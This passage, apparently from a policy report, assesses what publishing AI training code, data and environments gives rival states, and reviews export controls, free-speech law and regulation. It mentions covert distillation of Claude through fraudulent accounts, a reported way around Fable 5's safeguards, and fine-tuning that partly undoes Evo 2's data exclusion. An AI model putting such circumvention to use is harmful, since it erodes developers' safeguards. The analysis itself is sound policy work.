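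For a state with plenty of ordinary web text, the valuable part of a data release is probably the program that selects the training text. It's small, it works on text the developer never saw, and a state can adapt it to its own language and archives. Li and colleagues have already published theirs, so another developer's program helps only as far as it improves on that one, which may be very little for most fully open releases. The filters behind the best closed models could be much more useful, but no outsider has been able to test them.

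### Tasks and feedback that laboratories can buy

Later stages of training need material that is not available on the web. A developer that wants its model to make good slides might buy a working imitation of PowerPoint, tasks to do in it, and a marking scheme written by consultants. Such a package is called a reinforcement-learning environment. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that, for programming, suppliers buy companies' old code and records of the bugs that engineers found and fixed, which are used to check a model's repairs.

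American companies sell these packages to both American and Chinese laboratories. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu* names Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing among the sellers, and Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance among the buyers. Industry sources told Forbes that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American suppliers. ChinaTalk gives about the same total, which may well come from the same sources. It also found at least nine companies that sell to China.

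Some suppliers depend on Chinese customers much more than others. Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026) cites Forbes' figures, which show that these customers provide at least $50 million a year in recurring revenue for AfterQuery, around half its total, but only 2% of quarterly revenue for the much larger Mercor. The article covers a report by Consumer Action for a Strong Economy, an advocacy group that wants the US government to restrict some of these sales.

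In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China found that American firms "are helping supply the data that trains PRC models". In the same finding, they attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities taken from American models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes an investigation mainly of American companies, such as Airbnb and DoorDash, that use Chinese models. The committees also consulted AI developers and received classified briefings, so their evidence on data may come largely from companies that compete with the Chinese laboratories. Forbes and ChinaTalk, though, had their own documents or data on the sales.

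Buying environments that other laboratories have already tested also saves computation. Many environments are bad, because the imitation software has faults or the marking scheme rewards the wrong thing, and a laboratory finds this out only by using computation to try them. Chinese laboratories have reportedly bought exactly the products that OpenAI and Anthropic bought, since those are likely to work. ChinaTalk cites a study in which the model's practice attempts took up more than 70% of the time in this stage of training. Generating these attempts also depends heavily on fast memory, which Chinese chips lack, so a tested environment saves a Chinese laboratory some of its scarcest hardware.

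American laboratories can pay four or five times the normal price for exclusive use of an environment, but the supplier can still avoid the same mistakes when it builds something similar for the next customer. Exclusive material can also be stolen. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* says that a criminal group announced in March 2026 that it had taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, and was reportedly asking $1 million for it. Mercor pays its contractors more than that every day, but it isn't known how much of the data was usable for training.

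### Copying answers from other models

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, gives a laboratory similar material without hiring experts. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller ones. The dispute is over covert distillation of closed American models, whose owners forbid it and do not sell access in China.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. By comparison, the fastest team in the previous section took two months to rebuild a method.

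The numbers later grew much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, Alibaba collected about 300 billion tokens, close to the 330 billion the K2 Team used to fine-tune its largest model.

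Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the most public case. On 22 July 2026, six days after the model's announcement, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable on a large scale to help develop Kimi K3. Kratsios cited information held by the US government (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*) but did not publish it.

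*Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, had already denied on 21 July that K3 was a distilled copy of existing models. Huang attributed its performance to original work on the architecture and training, including an optimizer that achieves with 20 trillion tokens what would otherwise take 40 trillion. The same article reports that Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and strongly criticised the release, accepted that distillation could not explain how good K3 was. His view is unusually persuasive because OpenAI competes with Moonshot and has itself complained about distillation.

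Several AI researchers also objected to Kratsios' accusation, calling it political or reckless, pointing to the lack of evidence, and noting that nobody holds copyright in a model's output (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, because Fable had become public only on 1 July.

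Some evidence supports the other side. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, analysed K3's answers statistically and found that it called itself Claude in a significant share of them, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Training on Claude's answers would explain this, but it could also happen by accident, since the web now contains a lot of text that Claude wrote.

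Xian's argument doesn't rule out all use of Claude's output. Nobody could have pretrained K3 in 15 days, but the K2 Team's reinforcement learning and final fine-tuning took only 13.3 days, so Moonshot could in principle have used some of Fable's answers at the end of training. It could also have used older Claude models for months beforehand. Anthropic's September account of Moonshot mostly concerns Opus, an older family. Most plausibly, Moonshot used Claude's output to some extent and did most of the important work itself. How much the output helped is still unknown.

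### What publication adds when data is for sale

If a state can buy equivalent data, publication saves it roughly the purchase price at most, plus the time spent finding a good supplier. The six Chinese laboratories each spend an average of about $83 million a year. At about $25,000 per H100, the processors for a site like the one Humain plans in Saudi Arabia would cost roughly $1 billion. A state that can pay for frontier-scale computing can usually pay for data too. Publication would matter more to Switzerland, or to a national project that had spent most of its money on chips. It would also matter to Russia, Iran and North Korea, because reputable American suppliers would be unlikely to sell to them.

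This kind of data also goes out of date. ChinaTalk notes that suppliers hurry to sell each product to as many customers as possible before better models make it worthless. Laboratories can eventually ask a strong model to write the tasks instead. A developer that publishes its tasks a year after using them therefore gives away much less than one that publishes immediately.

Distillation has a different limit. LawAI, a legal research organisation, stresses that people distilling a model never see its weights or source code. They get the model's answers but not the developer's list of tasks, its marking schemes or the simulated software used to train the model. Developers of closed models also try to hide their models' full reasoning and block suspicious accounts. Publishing the original training material would remove all these obstacles.

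If the developer has published the weights, anyone can question the model freely and see its full reasoning, so publishing example answers adds little. The simulated software and marking schemes are harder to recover from the weights, though a strong model can write new ones. Publishing expert-made data therefore helps most by showing which tasks were worth the computation.

### Dangerous data in biology

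Arguments about price and imitation are not enough to judge the risk of publishing hazardous data, such as measurements of how changes to a virus affect its ability to infect people. These datasets can be small, and using them may not take a huge data centre. Chai Discovery trained its protein model in a month on only 128 processors. A lack of computing power stops most people from using a large language model's training code, but it gives much less protection against the misuse of hazardous data.

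Researchers writing in *Science* in 2026 proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels for such material, modelled on the safety levels that laboratories use for handling microbes. Most biological data would stay open, and controls would become stricter as the data became more useful for teaching a model to predict or design dangerous properties. At the top level, only approved researchers would have access, under close supervision. The argument for acting early is that the experiments that produce such data are expensive and few laboratories can do them, so controlling the data at its source is much easier than controlling every model that might learn from it.

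Current US export controls leave a gap for published data. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that a company may need a licence to share proprietary information about producing certain pathogens with foreigners, even inside the United States. The rules do not apply to published information, so a controlled dataset can stop being controlled once its owner makes it generally available and foreign states can get it.

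Some developers already leave out hazardous data and publish the rest. In 2025, the Arc Institute in California released Evo 2, a model of DNA, with its weights, code and training data, but excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Researchers found that further training on such genomes could partly undo this safeguard. Leaving data out protects best when it is not available elsewhere, but many viral genomes have been public for decades.

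Filtering has worked better in language models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still performed poorly on the subject after 300 million tokens of further training on such text, and filtering did not reduce their other abilities. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Filtering would therefore do little against a state that already had the information, although it could stop someone who had only the model.

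### Dangerous data in hacking

Withers wrote in 2024 that models were not yet good at sophisticated hacking, partly because there was little public data on working attacks and how people develop them. A state that had such data could fine-tune a downloaded model on it. He therefore wanted the US government to check regularly whether adversaries had private datasets that would make open-weight models more dangerous.

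Models have since become very good at hacking, and a test by Moonshot suggests that much of this ability does not depend on specialised data. Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company removed material about cyberattacks from its training text and reinforcement-learning environments but kept general programming. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the published model scored 81% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's predecessor had scored 33%.

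The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but took away only about a sixth of the improvement over the older model. Most of the skill apparently came with being better at programming in general. Anthropic similarly reports that, in its own distillation research, models trained on exchanges copied from a stronger model became more capable in biology and hacking even when those exchanges contained little about either. Specialised data still helps, but withholding it is no longer enough to keep a strong model from being useful to an attacker.

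If Moonshot published the training data of K3.1 Pro, the release would presumably not include the cyberattack material. The risk would come from publishing the data Moonshot had removed, because someone with the weights could then try to teach the model the missing skills. A filter that finds dangerous material so it can be deleted can also help someone collect it, so a developer may have good reason to publish its ordinary filters and keep this one private.

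### Whether states have this data already

Countries with large offensive hacking services already have private collections of attacks that they developed, bought or captured. A published collection would give the United States, China or Russia little beyond any techniques that were new to them. It would help a criminal group more, or a smaller state just starting out. Of the three kinds of data, this one comes closest to Shevlane and Dafoe's account, in which the strongest actors gain least.

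Biology is less clear. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of Claude use associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had military uses. So some states have relevant research programmes and want AI to help with them. They could do many of the necessary experiments themselves, though this would take time and money.

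However, new measurements from a difficult experiment differ from a collection of known attacks, because perhaps no state has them yet. Publishing them would save even a well-equipped state the work of the experiment, and would give a weaker actor data it could not have produced. To do harm with what a model learned from the data, the weaker actor would still need a laboratory and skilled people, which are the things it is most likely to lack. A state with a secret weapons programme has both. For rare biological data, weak actors may therefore gain the most knowledge, but states could still pose the larger practical danger.

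## What export rules, AI laws and developers do about code and data

An American developer ordinarily needs no export licence to publish its training code or data. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) control exports of civilian goods, software and know-how with possible military uses, but they exclude anything already public. *§ 734.7 Published*, from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), treats unclassified software or technology as published once it is available to everyone "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example in an open library or through unlimited distribution at a conference. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* shows that the exclusion still stood in August 2026. A separate exclusion in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) covers software from fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish.

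The exclusion for published material has exceptions for some encryption software and for files that a machine can use to make guns. The Commerce Department could presumably add one for training code but has not.

The regulations apply to code that a company keeps private. Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that they have long covered source code and non-public technical data. Most transfers of ordinary software still need no licence, because the rules require one only for certain items, countries, recipients or uses. A laboratory would need a licence to email its training code to Russian military intelligence, but not to post the same code on a public website, where the agency could also download it.

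This wording favours the least cautious kind of release, which is open publication. If a developer shares its code only with vetted researchers who promise not to pass it on, the code does not count as published, so export law still applies to those copies.

The regulations apply less clearly to training data. They define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. Measurements from a weapons-related experiment might qualify, but a general collection of web pages probably wouldn't.

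### Controls on weights and on access

In January 2025 the Biden administration added ECCN 4E091 to the export control list. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a forum post, criticises the broad exemption for models with public weights, which left most open development outside the rule. The entry also did not cover training code or data, so a laboratory could have published the code that produced its controlled weights. Mondaq reports that the Trump administration adopted a policy of not enforcing the rule.

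The threshold would have become outdated anyway, because according to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have fallen below it. More efficient methods made the rule on weights less effective, and the rule did nothing to slow the spread of those methods.

On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration's Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even its own foreign employees in the United States. The department acted after an Amazon researcher reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. On 26 June the department let a list of trusted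 partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls, which had lasted nearly three weeks, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026).

The letter relied on the department's power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and its power to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mondaq calls the use of both powers unprecedented. The department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled item. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

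The directive controlled the use of two models and did not mention training code or data. As Reddie observes, the weights and training data of such models stay in the United States while people worldwide use them. But the episode shows how quickly the government can act against a single company. The government could send a similar letter about a laboratory's private training code, and its legal position would be stronger because the regulations already cover source code. It is much less clear that a letter could stop a developer from publishing the code, because the regulations do not cover published code.

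A licence requirement on private code would also affect the laboratory's own staff, because under the EAR, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading American laboratories at up to 70%. Some of them are now citizens or permanent residents, whom the rule would not affect, but a strict control could still deny many engineers access to the programs they write.

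### NTIA's recommendation to monitor

In July 2024, NTIA responded to its consultation by recommending that the government leave open weights unrestricted for the time being, collect evidence on their risks and benefits, and keep the ability to act if the evidence changed. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) notes that the report dealt almost entirely with weights, although NTIA had also asked about data and source code in question 2a. The paper finds the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan similarly narrow, since it treats "open source" and "open weight" as equivalent.

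Monitoring is a suitable response when there is so little direct evidence. But an agency that tracked only how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones would miss most of the effects of published code, because a state can use the code in models it never releases. The agency would also have to track which foreign laboratories adapt American training software and how long they take to match methods that developers have kept private. Some of this is visible from outside. For example, Huawei maintains software that runs Nvidia's Megatron on Huawei chips.

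### Source code as speech

If the US government banned people from publishing training code, it would probably have to defend the ban under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Two cases about encryption are the closest precedents.

In the first, Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, along with a paper about it and instructions in English. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence. In May 1999 a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. The majority reasoned that people write source code partly for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas precisely. It also found serious faults in the licensing scheme: officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent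 with national security or foreign policy, there was no deadline once an application reached the president, and applicants could not appeal to a court.

The ruling has no legal force. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the dispute ended before they ruled. Rozenshtein (2024) writes in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that other courts have often cited it anyway.

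The second case, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), still counts as precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department would let him export a printed book chapter containing such code but required a licence for the electronic version. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges added that national security can sometimes outweigh this protection, but the government has to show that the harm is real and not conjectural, and that the restriction will reduce it "in a direct and material way". They sent the case back to the lower court because the regulations had changed, and did not decide whether this restriction met that test.

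Code can be regulated even when it is protected as speech. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it.

Training code resembles the encryption program Snuffle more than model weights do, because engineers write it in a readable language and learn from one another's versions. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment likely protects training algorithms but not weights, and Rozenshtein agrees about weights. But a Lawfare article argues that language models are a form of pure speech, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks the law is unclear. If Mark and Scher are right, the government could restrict weights more easily than code, even though RAND's workshop report suggests that some methods are worth more to a rival state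 than any single model.

The evidence on rebuilding times would weaken a government's case under the *Junger* standard. ByteDance and Tsinghua University needed eight weeks to rebuild DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method from a paper. A judge might well doubt that banning code materially reduces a harm if a foreign laboratory can write the same code two months later. The government would have a stronger case for banning code that reveals a leading laboratory's unpublished methods, which a rival might need much longer to find. But those laboratories rarely want to publish their code, so the ban would mostly affect universities and non-profits such as Ai2, whose code adds the least risk.

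Mark and Scher also consider the stronger measure of classifying some AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act does with nuclear research. They favour the idea but expect it to face the hardest legal test. Courts presume that a ban on publication is unconstitutional, and the government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Giving a foreign laboratory a few months' head start probably wouldn't qualify, but a dataset that directly helped someone make a pathogen more infectious might. The encryption cases offer little guidance on data because they concerned programs.

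American law also has limited reach. Under a US ban, everyone would still have access to K2 Horizon, Apertus and the methods that DeepSeek and Alibaba publish.

### Europe asks for disclosure and China has not decided

The European Union's AI Act encourages developers to disclose more. It requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training content. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with public weights and information about its architecture and use, are exempt from the documentation duties but must still publish the summary. The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model does if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and regulators gained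 the power to enforce them in August 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser.

Even K2 Horizon's largest model is well below that threshold. The exemption therefore covers today's fully open models, whose recipes add little for a state with large computing resources. But it doesn't require developers to publish their recipes. Nobel and colleagues criticise the Act for rewarding developers that publish their weights but withhold their training data and fine-tuning methods.

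The summary is meant mainly for copyright holders and others who want to know whether a developer used their material. In the European Commission's template, developers name the large public datasets they used and the websites they scraped most heavily. Groups have rebuilt Llama's data from a list of seven sources, so a foreign laboratory could learn something from these names. But the summary omits the exact mixture and the selection programs, which mattered so much in the experiments with web text, so it would probably save an experienced laboratory very little time. California has had its own law on disclosing training data since January 2026.

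China regulates AI services more closely than AI releases. A company must pass a security assessment and register its model before offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public, and it is responsible for the training data. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that over 700 models had completed this process by the end of 2025. The process gives Chinese officials information about models, but it was not designed to control what foreigners may download.

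In a speech in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for open source and openness, but also for security and "controllability". Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government had not yet decided how to balance these aims. It could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so its officials evidently did not consider the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable. Webster thinks a growing danger of cyberattacks on China is a more likely reason for a crackdown than fear of dissidents, whom the state already monitors closely. Moonshot was still able to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

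A Chinese restriction on technical reports and code could slow middle-tier states such as the UAE, South Korea and Switzerland more than an American restriction would. Developers in those states would lose one of their main sources of methods, while the leading American laboratories would lose relatively little.

### What developers withhold, and why

Most developers already withhold their training code and data, citing mainly commercial or legal reasons. Nobel and colleagues quote the French company Mistral, which told users of its first open-weight model that it could not share details of its training or datasets because the field was so competitive. They also cite the copyright lawsuits against OpenAI as an example of the liability that visible data can bring. A government that wanted less publication would therefore need to do very little about the largest companies, as long as their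 incentives stayed the same.

Some developers try to control who uses their models by setting licence terms. Meta's Llama licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission, and another policy prohibits certain uses. These terms can affect a competitor with assets in the United States, but they did not stop researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army from adapting Llama. A similar licence on training code would be no better at stopping a state.

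### Deciding component by component

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma propose deciding how open each part of an AI system should be, instead of choosing between open and closed for the whole system. They list eight parts: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (standing instructions that shape a model's answers), operational controls and records, applications, and people. A policymaker would start from a goal, find the part that matters most for it and the organisation that controls that part, and then decide how open the part should be.

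For a government worried about foreign laboratories, this is a clear improvement on rules that mention only weights. The government could leave ordinary web text public, restrict a small collection of hazardous measurements, and treat a frontier laboratory's training code separately from both. Nobel and colleagues also see a political advantage in giving policymakers alternatives to a complete ban, which becomes a serious option when they think of openness as all or nothing.

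One objection, which the proposal acknowledges, is that the components work together. A regulator could approve a developer's data filters, optimiser settings and reinforcement-learning tasks one at a time, each for good reasons, and so allow the release of an almost complete training recipe. The categories also overlap. A program that selects training text is code, but a rival can use it to reproduce much of the value of the data. If the rules were stricter for one category than another, developers would have some freedom to choose which category their material fell under.

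Sorting by component also leaves out how advanced the model is. K2 Horizon's training code and Anthropic's belong to the same category, but their value to a Chinese laboratory is very different. Just Security has recommended judging open models one by one instead of imposing general export controls. A regulator could combine the two approaches by examining separate components only for models near the frontier. That would spare universities and small developers most of the paperwork, though someone would have to keep redefining the frontier as methods improved.

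The proposal is a framework for further legal research, not a draft law. It describes the choices well but does not specify how many months of uplift would justify closing a component.

### Five options

The table compares five policies that a government or a developer could adopt.

| Option | States it would slow | How | Who else would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything at once | None | | The developer, whose competitors get its methods |
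| Publish code after a delay | States in the middle, and China's best laboratories for a few months | They must wait or rebuild it | Universities, start-ups and safety researchers |
| Withhold only hazardous data | States with secret biological programmes, and those new to offensive hacking | They must run the experiments or collect the attacks themselves | Researchers working on vaccines and computer security |
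| Give vetted access | Any state whose people fail the vetting | They get no copy of the code or data | Small companies, and researchers from countries not approved |
| Control chips | China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the Gulf states if their licences lapse | They have less computing power for training and experiments | Chip makers, cloud companies and partner countries |

Delaying the publication of code slows a laboratory only until it could have rebuilt the method itself. Suppose a strong Chinese laboratory would need three months to rebuild a method and a less experienced national laboratory would need twelve. If the developer publishes its code immediately, the release saves the strong laboratory three months and the weaker one twelve. If the developer waits six months, the release saves the strong laboratory no time but still saves the weaker one six months. A government mainly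 worried about China's best laboratories would therefore have little reason to ask for a delay longer than those laboratories need to rebuild the code.

If the strong laboratory publishes its own version, as ByteDance and Tsinghua did, the weaker one gets the method after three months anyway. A delay also works badly if everyone else stops publishing during it, because the weaker laboratory then has nothing to learn from. A delay hurts outside safety researchers more when models are changing quickly. They would still get the code, but the developer may already have replaced the model by then.

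Withholding knowledge has occasionally set a capable state back by years. Mark and Scher recount how, from 1940, physicists outside Germany agreed not to publish some of their results, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong, turned to heavy water and never obtained enough. But Germany had few teams working on the problem, and the experiment was hard to repeat. Dozens of AI laboratories test similar ideas every month, so such a mistake would probably not last long.

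Withholding only the hazardous data would burden the fewest people, because the training code and nearly all the data would stay public and the affected researchers could still apply for access. But it would do almost nothing about the broader worry that a rival state will train better models. Moonshot's test, in which the model kept most of its hacking skill without the specialised data, suggests that this option would help more in biology than in computer security.

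Vetted access can preserve much of the scrutiny that publication allows, but it is harder to maintain for code than for a dataset that researchers only need to search. Engineers who want to build on a training program generally need the program itself, and any of them could pass it on. Vetted access therefore becomes more like publication as a developer admits more people. Just Security similarly criticizes export controls on open models because they would require developers to check every user's identity, which would end open access. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* adds that people on several continents maintain the common open-source frameworks, so broad or vague restrictions could split projects that American laboratories also use.

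Chip controls still work after publication. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right points in the supply chain. The same applies to training code, because anyone who copies it still needs processors for a large run, and few companies make them.

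Graylin and Rosenwasser doubt that denying China access works even for chips. They point out that Chinese models caught up during three years of tightening restrictions, and that Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington allowed limited sales. They think the controls pushed China to build cheaper and more open technology of its own. This explains China's strategy reasonably well, but the narrower gap between Chinese and American models doesn't show that the controls failed, because nobody knows how small it would be without them. High prices for Nvidia racks in China also suggest a real shortage.

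The more serious problem is that a state with methods as good as Anthropic's may need fewer chips for a frontier training run than regulators assume, as the earlier estimate for Humain's planned site suggests. Chip controls therefore depend partly on the best methods staying private. A government that relies on these controls has more reason than others to want leading laboratories to delay publishing their code.

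Closing all American releases would go further than any of the five options, and it could help Chinese developers. Most governments, universities and start-ups cannot train a frontier model, and according to another Just Security article, they would build on Chinese open-weight models if there were no American ones. This argument is weaker for training code, because far fewer of them can use it. Those able to use it are mostly the states in the middle, and without American code they could still adapt whatever DeepSeek, Alibaba and IFM publish.
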